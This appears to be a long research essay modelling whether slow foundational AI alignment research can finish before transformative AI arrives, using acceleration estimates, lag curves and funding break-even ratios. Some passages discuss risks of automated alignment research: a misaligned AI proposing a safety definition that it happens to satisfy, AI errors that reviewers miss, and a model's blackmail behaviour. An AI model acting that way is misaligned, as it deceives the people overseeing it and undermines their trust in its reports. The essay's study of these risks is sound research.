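Soares was arguing against researchers who justified work on AI capabilities because it also helped alignment. He thought they were making progress that many people could make in parallel, while using up the years needed for research that has to be done in sequence. He considered observing the behaviour of current systems mostly parallel, and finding the right concepts for thinking about minds mostly serial. Fields sometimes advance only when a new generation learns an inadequate framework well enough to see what is wrong with it. If alignment needs three rounds of that, Soares argued,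 five years won't be enough, however many talented people join.

One commenter objected that Soares's examples, such as general relativity, were nearly all theoretical, whereas engineers can divide their work much more easily, as the rapid technological progress of wartime suggests. Someone replied that the difference was real but that alignment had not reached the engineering stage. If alignment follows the path Muehlhauser describes, from philosophy to engineering, a large workforce will help most near the end.

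Another commenter thought the model assumed that someone could assign researchers to the right problems in advance. People may need a lot of parallel exploration to discover which problems deserve 25 years of work. A third asked whether building AGI also has a serial part. If it does, extra parallel work on capabilities might not bring AGI much closer, and alignment researchers would lose less time than Soares feared. The commenter suspected that Soares thought AGI needed few, if any, further insights that require serial work.

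In a separate discussion of how to speed up serial work, people suggested giving theorists expert tutors and relieving them of everyday chores. Someone else proposed hundreds of small teams with varied skills, expecting perhaps 1% to succeed. Having more teams would raise the chance that one finds an unusually fast route, which is valuable when the deadline is short, but it wouldn't make any particular route faster.

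The 25 years in the model are also years of human thought. Suppose AGI is 24 years away, but AI speeds up the serial work fivefold in the last two. The research then gets 22 + 10 = 32 effective years, more than the 25 it needs. Even if half the serial work stays at human speed, the total is 25.3 years, barely enough. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on whether AI can do the serial thinking itself before it becomes too dangerous to use. Adding more AI workers to the parallel tasks would not change his result.

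### Limits to running research in parallel

AI companies can run huge numbers of copies of a model, but even an automated research workforce of that size may not remove these delays. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual economic models overstate how easily such a workforce could do so, because they assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit.

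A factory can double its output by doubling its workers, land and machines, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work, have people do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and gives the example of a system that coordinates many AI agents on one project.

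Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, because some computations can't begin until others have finished. More chips allow more experiments at once, but making a single experiment finish sooner takes a technological advance such as faster chips. The second is coordination, since researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. Identical copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share records instantly, so they may coordinate much better than people. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off gain, but the number of researchers who can usefully work together would still be finite.

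What happens after automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual models hold and AI progress can accelerate explosively.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

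Hardly anyone has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work.

These limits slow alignment research, but they also slow AI development and push back the deadline. The dangerous case is one in which automation shortens T more than L. That would happen if alignment theory is much more serial than AI development, as Soares's view of theory implies.

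More copies are only one way for AI to help. Trammell expects individual models to develop better judgement about research, and thinks developers could eventually make them more varied than a human team. In 2026 the copies were still too alike, and he remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This lack of variety is a particular concern for alignment theory, where a shared mistaken assumption may already have held back several lines of human research.

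### How much faster AI research had become by late 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

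That figure is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR's main measurement, based on Anthropic's index of model capabilities, was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

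METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In the AI Futures Project's November update, Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times (roughly 2^0.8), which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

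A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress may require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much larger, starting from a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment. The argument goes like this:

1. AI capabilities depend on both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
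2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up might be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra compares it to a "time warp bubble" in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside, and doubts that any number of extra people could have achieved the same thing. If this is right, the speed-up gives alignment more serial time, which Soares thought it would lack.

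However, the tenfold figure comes from a formula with assumed weights, and staff often misjudge their own productivity. The figure is an estimate of how much faster people would have to work to produce the same overall result, so it doesn't show that any single chain of difficult reasoning now takes a tenth of the time.

In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, but humans remained involved. Weeks later, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026).

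The two statements may be compatible, since AI could have contributed a great deal to a particular model while the company's overall rate of progress stayed near its earlier trend. The October report deserves more weight as a measurement because it was a formal assessment, while the November remark was an executive's explanation of a success. But the report is slightly older, and a few weeks made a difference that year.

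Scientists outside AI companies seem to have gained less. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times on a 40-hour week. They spent most of the saved time on more research and ended up with a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a greater need to verify AI's output. The bottleneck had moved to a later stage, as we would expect from the half-the-work example.

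Each of these estimates implies a different chance that the research will pay off in time. The table applies them to the last two years before a 13-year deadline, with q set to 1.

| Estimate | Speed | Effective years | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October report | 1 | 13 | 43% |
| Codreanu and colleagues, time saved by scientists | 1.2 | 13.4 | 44% |
| Lifland and colleagues, overall AI progress | 1.7 | 14.4 | 48% |
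| Cotra, AI researchers' labour | 10 | 31 | 82% |

Nobody measured any of these speeds on alignment theory. Cotra's figure is for labour alone, so using it here assumes that theory needs little besides thought. That assumption is more plausible for theory than for machine learning, since theorists don't have to wait for training runs. But using the figure also assumes that AI helps as much with inventing concepts as with improving algorithms that have a clear score.

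### From proving theorems to finding concepts

Foundational alignment work resembles mathematics, where AI has beaten some forecasts by decades. If alignment theory consisted of proving conjectures that have already been stated, a fivefold speed-up would now seem a conservative estimate.

Famous conjectures have exact statements, and a computer can check a formal proof. Much of alignment theory, including the diamond problem, still lacks a statement to prove. For logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues had to choose a standard for good probabilities, then prove that an algorithm could meet it. An AI that proves theorems well could plausibly have found the proof, but it might not have thought of the standard.

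Proofs can still help researchers refine concepts. For example, researchers working on the shutdown problem can list the properties they want an agent to have and ask whether any set of preferences satisfies them all. If they prove that none does, they have to change the list. Suppose a theorist has to try ten definitions to find a good one, and each takes six months to work through. If AI cuts that to a week, the ten attempts take about ten weeks instead of five years, even if the theorist thinks of every definition without help.

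The hard part is recognising a good definition. A precise definition can produce many correct theorems and still miss what matters about real AI systems, as may have happened with parts of MIRI's work on idealised agents. A proof checker would accept all of those theorems, so people would still have to judge whether the definition fits real systems, and they might be no faster at that than before.

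*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of AI's answers, and more often when the task needed greater expertise. AI was therefore already influencing which ideas the scientists considered, though how they chose to use it may lag behind what it can do.

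AI has also begun to do alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's automated researchers succeeded on problems that people could already measure. Their success is strong evidence that AI can speed up engineering work such as correcting particular models, but much weaker evidence that it can speed up the stage before anyone knows what to measure.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued in 2013 over whether AI good enough to help with the research would be safe enough to rely on. This is less of a concern for mathematical proofs, because a checked proof is trustworthy even if the system that found it isn't. Proposed concepts can't be checked in the same way, and a misaligned AI could suggest a definition of safety that it happens to satisfy.

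The speed-up should therefore depend on what kind of work remains in a line of research. Suppose two lines each need four more years at the historical pace, and AI makes proofs and engineering five times faster but doesn't speed up the search for concepts. A line with one year of conceptual work left would finish in 1.6 years, while one with three years of conceptual work left would take 3.2. If the deadline were two years away, only the first would finish in time.

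## From the chance of being in time to the value of the work

A project that will probably be late can still be the best use of money if success would be valuable enough. The simplest way to allow for lateness is to multiply the project's value by its chance of being in time. By that rule, the five-year book in Ord's Forethought essay keeps 80% of its value, so it has to be only 1.25 times as valuable as a project that takes effect immediately to match it. Ord had once thought there was no time to write another book, and the calculation helped change his mind.

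Foundational research loses much more. Even if a line of research that begins in 2026 is certain to pay off eventually, it has a 45% chance of being in time on broad timelines and a 9% chance on short ones, assuming the baseline lag curve and a one-year adoption margin.

Ord added that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. If an hour of direct work does twice as much good now as it would in five years, the book has to be 2.5 times as valuable as the alternative rather than 1.25 times. A book three times as valuable would still be worth writing, but one twice as valuable would not. Ord guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because a person's best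 option is often several times better than the next.

### What a head start is worth

Starting foundational research in 2015 also meant that it could pay off sooner than if others had started it later. Suppose a line of research takes 13 years, so it pays off in 2028 if it starts in 2015 and in 2033 if it starts in 2020. If the results are needed a year before AI arrives, the earlier start makes a difference only if AI arrives between 2029 and 2034. It would make no difference if AI arrived in 2027, when the research would be late either way, or in 2045, when it would be in time either way.

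In general, a head start of Δ years matters only when the deadline falls between the earlier payoff date and the later one. With T counted from the earlier start, the gain is

q × Σ w(T) × (F(T) − F(T − Δ))

where F is zero for negative times. The table shows the gain from starting in 2015 instead of 2020, with q set to 1.

| AI arrives | Start in 2015 | Start in 2020 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35% | 13% | 22 points |
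| 2029 | 43% | 22% | 21 points |
| 2033 | 56% | 39% | 17 points |
| 2038 | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| 2053 | 87% | 83% | 4 points |
| 2126 | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| **Broad average** | 71% | 60% | 11 points |
| **Short average** | 46% | 26% | 20 points |

Without the adoption margin, the average gains are 10 and 19 points. With a q of 50%, they halve.

The head start is worth more on short timelines, even though the research is less likely to succeed on them. If AI arrives in 2027, many lines of research will be close to finishing, and the five-year head start determines whether they finish in time, whereas by 2053 most will have had time to finish whichever year they started. The baseline curve is steepest at about eight years, so extra time helps most when the deadline is near that point.

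A head start also helps little when the deadline is too close. If AI had arrived in 2020, starting in 2015 would have added only 5 points. Similarly, starting in 2026 rather than 2031 adds 9 points on broad timelines but only 5 on short ones, because most of the short deadlines come too soon for either start.

### Whether someone else would have done it

The expected value of a project is the product of all the factors so far and B, the size of the benefit. A project with a 5% chance of being in time has a higher expected value than one with a 50% chance if its benefit would be more than ten times as large. B is far larger for research that meets the strict standard of payoff than for research that meets only the lenient one.

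The value also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Let r be the chance that someone else would have begun the same research Δ years later and needed the same time to finish it. The expected benefit of starting early is then

B × (on-time probability − r × on-time probability of the later start)

If nobody else would ever have done the work, r is zero and the early researchers get credit for the full chance of being in time, which is 71% on broad timelines and 46% on short ones. If someone else would certainly have begun it in 2020, r is 100% and the early researchers get credit only for the head start, which is 11 points on broad timelines and 20 on short ones. At an r of 80%, the credit is 23 points on broad timelines and 25 on short ones. The early start is worth more on short timelines than on broad ones when r is above about 75%.

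MIRI's researchers deliberately chose problems that ordinary AI research was likely to neglect, which suggests a low r. Muehlhauser's examples of ideas that arrived decades late also suggest a low r. But Steinhardt found that someone had already explored nearly every promising idea he had, which suggests a higher one. A low r seems more plausible for the most theoretical work, since few people outside MIRI were interested in the Löbian obstacle.

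### Influence in early and late worlds

A result that arrives in time may also do more good in some worlds than in others. Call this leverage, λ(T). Leaving replacement aside, the value of a project becomes

B × q × Σ w(T) × λ(T) × F(T)

Ord discussed when to do such work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Cotton-Barratt writes in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that Ord's considerations mostly favour setting a direction and building up the field first, and working on the problem itself later. Foundational research doesn't fit neatly into either stage, because it tackles the problem directly but can also help later researchers choose what to work on.

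Cotton-Barratt thought uncertainty about the deadline was a reason to do more direct work early, because only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many more will have a chance to prepare for AI that arrives late. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work, x. An extra unit of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/x. If researchers will do 1,000 years of work before an early deadline and 10,000 before a late one, an extra year of work raises the chance of success ten times as much if the deadline is early.

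His model for the direct value of work multiplies three ratios, comparing AI that arrives within twenty years with AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates, with these medians:

- AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive in the early period as in the later one.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, because people can see the near future more clearly.
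- The later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

The product is 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in the total work so far remains a 1% increase permanently. The later problem had already received about three times as much work, so the product in this model is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two results.

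The direct model's result ranges from 0.12, using the lowest answer to each question, to 153, using the highest. Timelines have shortened since those estimates were made. Two of the five dates in the broad distribution now fall before 2035 and two fall in the fifty years after that, so the ratio of probabilities is about 1 instead of 0.22. If nothing else had changed, the direct model would give 15 and the growth model 3, both in favour of early AI. But many more people now work on early AI, which should lower both numbers.

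#### The case for weighting early years

*Timelines to what?*, a blog post about career planning, takes the argument for early leverage further. It estimates when the most important decisions will happen, rather than when transformative AI will arrive, since some of those decisions come after its arrival. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed figures of roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The post multiplies the share before 2029 by three and the share after 2036 by one third, because early scenarios are more neglected and it is easier to see what would help in them. After rescaling so that the weights sum to 100%, 44% falls before 2029 and 13% after 2036.

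These crude multipliers come from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, but they show how badly early leverage can hurt slow research. Applied to the arrival dates in the broad distribution, they cut the average on-time chance of a new foundational line from 45% to 28%. On short timelines, it falls from 9% to under 2%, because nearly all of that 9% comes from the case in which AI arrives in 2040. The post also argues that research aimed at long timelines is at a disadvantage both because later years are less neglected and because the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like by then.

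#### The case against

Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage argues that it isn't obvious people can do the most in worlds where AI research is automated early. It compares full automation by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Later dates leave more time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight more years.

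The note also points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Its two forecasters multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures of collective reasoning. Both rated the 2035 future highest, at 29% and 54% above the 2027 one. On those figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

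The note concludes that experienced people who can start direct work immediately probably have the most leverage if AI comes soon. Funders probably have more leverage if it comes nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. This distinction matters for foundational research, which needs both years of funding and people who already understand the problem.

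Neither case settles the shape of λ. A difference of 30–50% in the value of the future is too small to cancel a threefold multiplier for neglectedness, but that multiplier is little better than a guess. Forethought's forecasters said they could easily have ranked the 2027 future first if they had made their estimates on another day. Moderately higher leverage in early worlds seems reasonable for direct work, but a ninefold gap between the years before 2029 and the years after 2036 needs better evidence than one repurposed survey.

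### Unfinished research as instructions for AI

In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argued that research can be valuable even if it misses its deadline, whereas so far we have counted such research as worthless. If AI systems take over alignment research, people could direct them to work on even a very incomplete human agenda, instead of relying more on the AI's own judgement about what to work on. Nesov concluded that theorists should make as much partial progress as they can in the time left, even on research that humans alone would need decades to make practical. He thought this applied especially to agent foundations, since interpretability is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

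Let s be the value of an unfinished but sound line as a fraction of a finished one. If P is the on-time probability, including q, the expected benefit becomes

B × (P + s × (q − P))

For research begun in 2015 with a q of 50%, an s of 10% raises the expected benefit by 4% on broad timelines and 12% on short ones. An s of 50% raises it by 21% on broad timelines and 60% on short ones. Partial progress therefore matters most when the research is likely to be late, as Nesov expected.

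But the case for funding another year of work depends on how much that year would improve the instructions, not on the value of past progress. An AI can read MIRI's existing papers whether or not anyone pays for more work.

One way to improve them is to make them more precise. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, predicted that AI would become very good at formal proofs while it was still poor at long projects. It urged theorists to write their definitions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and to prepare 100 to 1,000 questions each. Its author, an undergraduate, tried to start but found that nobody had formalised many of the necessary objects, such as Nash equilibria and probabilistic networks, and the project soon became too large for one person. The post predicted that AI would reach this level at proofs within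 a few months. It took longer, but AI had done so by late 2026, and a precise question was then much more valuable than when MIRI wrote its agenda.

#### Would the AI need the agenda?

Commenting on Nesov's post, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing. But he thought short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on current systems or policy. He added that theorists have an obvious motive for finding reasons to continue their work.

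Two experiments by Anthropic's researchers and fellows tested whether AI agents do better research when given directions, with conflicting results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine AI agents work on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. Agents that each began with a different, loosely stated direction improved faster and reached a better final score than agents that chose their own, which soon converged on a few approaches. Detailed ideas did worse than loose directions, though Claude had written the detailed ideas, and many sounded principled but failed in practice.

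*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, compared 30 runs that each started from a different human idea with 30 runs in which the agents picked their own direction. The ideas came from 28 experienced safety researchers. Both groups performed about equally well, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

The later result gives reason to doubt that AI will depend on human guidance, but it bears less on Nesov's argument than it seems to. All the agents had read a survey of the human literature before they started, so even the undirected ones were building on earlier human work. The experiment tested the value of adding one more human suggestion. Both teams also chose problems with a numerical score, which lets an agent find out for itself that a direction is bad. Agent foundations has no such score, so an agent that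 starts in the wrong place has much less to correct it.

Reports from people who work on the theory are mixed. In *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a 2026 discussion, one researcher called AI "Google Search Plus Plus" and said it found relevant known facts, wrote useful code and sometimes combined known results into a proof, but was almost always useless for anything new. The team was still testing the latest models, so this assessment may already be out of date.

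Many of the problems may not be ready to hand over to AI. A mathematician in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, another 2026 discussion, considered much of agent foundations either too hard or too poorly defined. One example is reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, since nobody has settled what properties such reasoning should have. Another mathematician in the discussion had used Claude and GPT to produce more than 100 pages of open problems, organised into eight agendas. If those problems turn out to be good, AI can write part of the agenda too; otherwise, human judgement about what to ask is as scarce as Nesov supposed.

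#### Could anyone trust the result?

An agenda is also worth little if people can't tell whether the AI has carried it out correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for safety, even without trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards them for work that human reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AIs can also make mistakes no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being tested.

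Agreement between studies is weaker evidence of safety when their errors are related. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If they rely on the same false assumption, it could be as high as 10%. Copies of one model share training and data, so their errors are likely to be related, and a reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

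Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks that people supervise badly. This strengthens Nesov's case in one way, since handing the choice of direction to AI would be risky. But it also means the human theorists who wrote the agenda may have chosen a bad direction without knowing it. Charbel-Raphaël worried about this, and suggested that future AI might need less guidance, but of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification.

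Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes an order of work that would reduce the danger, starting with research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. He is most hopeful about automating this kind of research, and wants to use a great deal of it to help automate conceptual research safely. On this plan, unfinished theory is most valuable where someone has already turned it into statements a machine can check. A tenth of the value of a finished line of research seems a fair guess for such work, but too high for a loose collection of philosophical ideas.

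### A slow project against a quick one

Suppose a funder can support one of two projects in 2026. The foundational project follows the baseline lag curve and has a q of 50%. The applied project has a median lag of one year, the same σ of 0.8, and a q of 80%. Its median lag is in line with the six to eighteen months that Anthropic's interpretability team now aims for. Both projects need a one-year margin.

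The applied project has a 77% chance of paying off in time on broad timelines and 39% on short ones. The foundational project has chances of 22% and 5%. The foundational project is the better choice if

B(foundational) ÷ B(applied) > P(applied) ÷ P(foundational)

where each P includes leverage if that varies between years. The table gives this break-even ratio for a new foundational line and for one that began in 2015 with a q of 50% and has not paid off yet. The rows with early leverage use the multipliers from *Timelines to what?*.

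| Foundational project | Leverage | Break-even, broad | Break-even, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line | Equal in all years | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| New line | Higher in early years | 5.4 | 26 |
| Line begun in 2015 | Equal in all years | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Line begun in 2015 | Higher in early years | 4.7 | 10 |

On broad timelines with equal leverage, foundational research has to offer about three and a half times the benefit of the applied project. That standard is modest if the theory could help with systems too capable for people to judge, while the applied work only improves the behaviour of current ones. On short timelines with early leverage, a new line of research would need 26 times the benefit, which few proposals could credibly claim. The old line does better in this case because eleven years of its lag have already passed.

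The ratio is very sensitive to q. If a new line has a 10% chance of ever paying off instead of 50%, its break-even with equal leverage rises to 17 on broad timelines and 43 on short ones. Doubts about whether the idea is good can therefore matter more than the difference between the two timelines.

Counting partial progress lowers the break-even ratio. If an unfinished line is worth a tenth of a finished one, but nothing when AI arrives as early as 2027, the ratio for a new line falls from 3.4 to 3.1 on broad timelines and from 8.6 to 5.5 on short ones. The ratio may fall further because AI companies might do the applied work anyway. They have commercial reasons to make their models behave well, and Anthropic fixed its blackmail problem without charitable funding. If there is an even chance that a company would do the applied project just as soon without outside funding, the expected benefit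 of funding it halves, and so does every ratio in the table.

A funder can split its budget among several kinds of work. If returns follow Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the best split is proportional to each kind's chance of being in time multiplied by its benefit. With equal benefits and equal leverage, new foundational research would get about 22% of the budget on broad timelines and 10% on short ones. If its benefit were five times as large as the other work's, it would get 59% and 37%.
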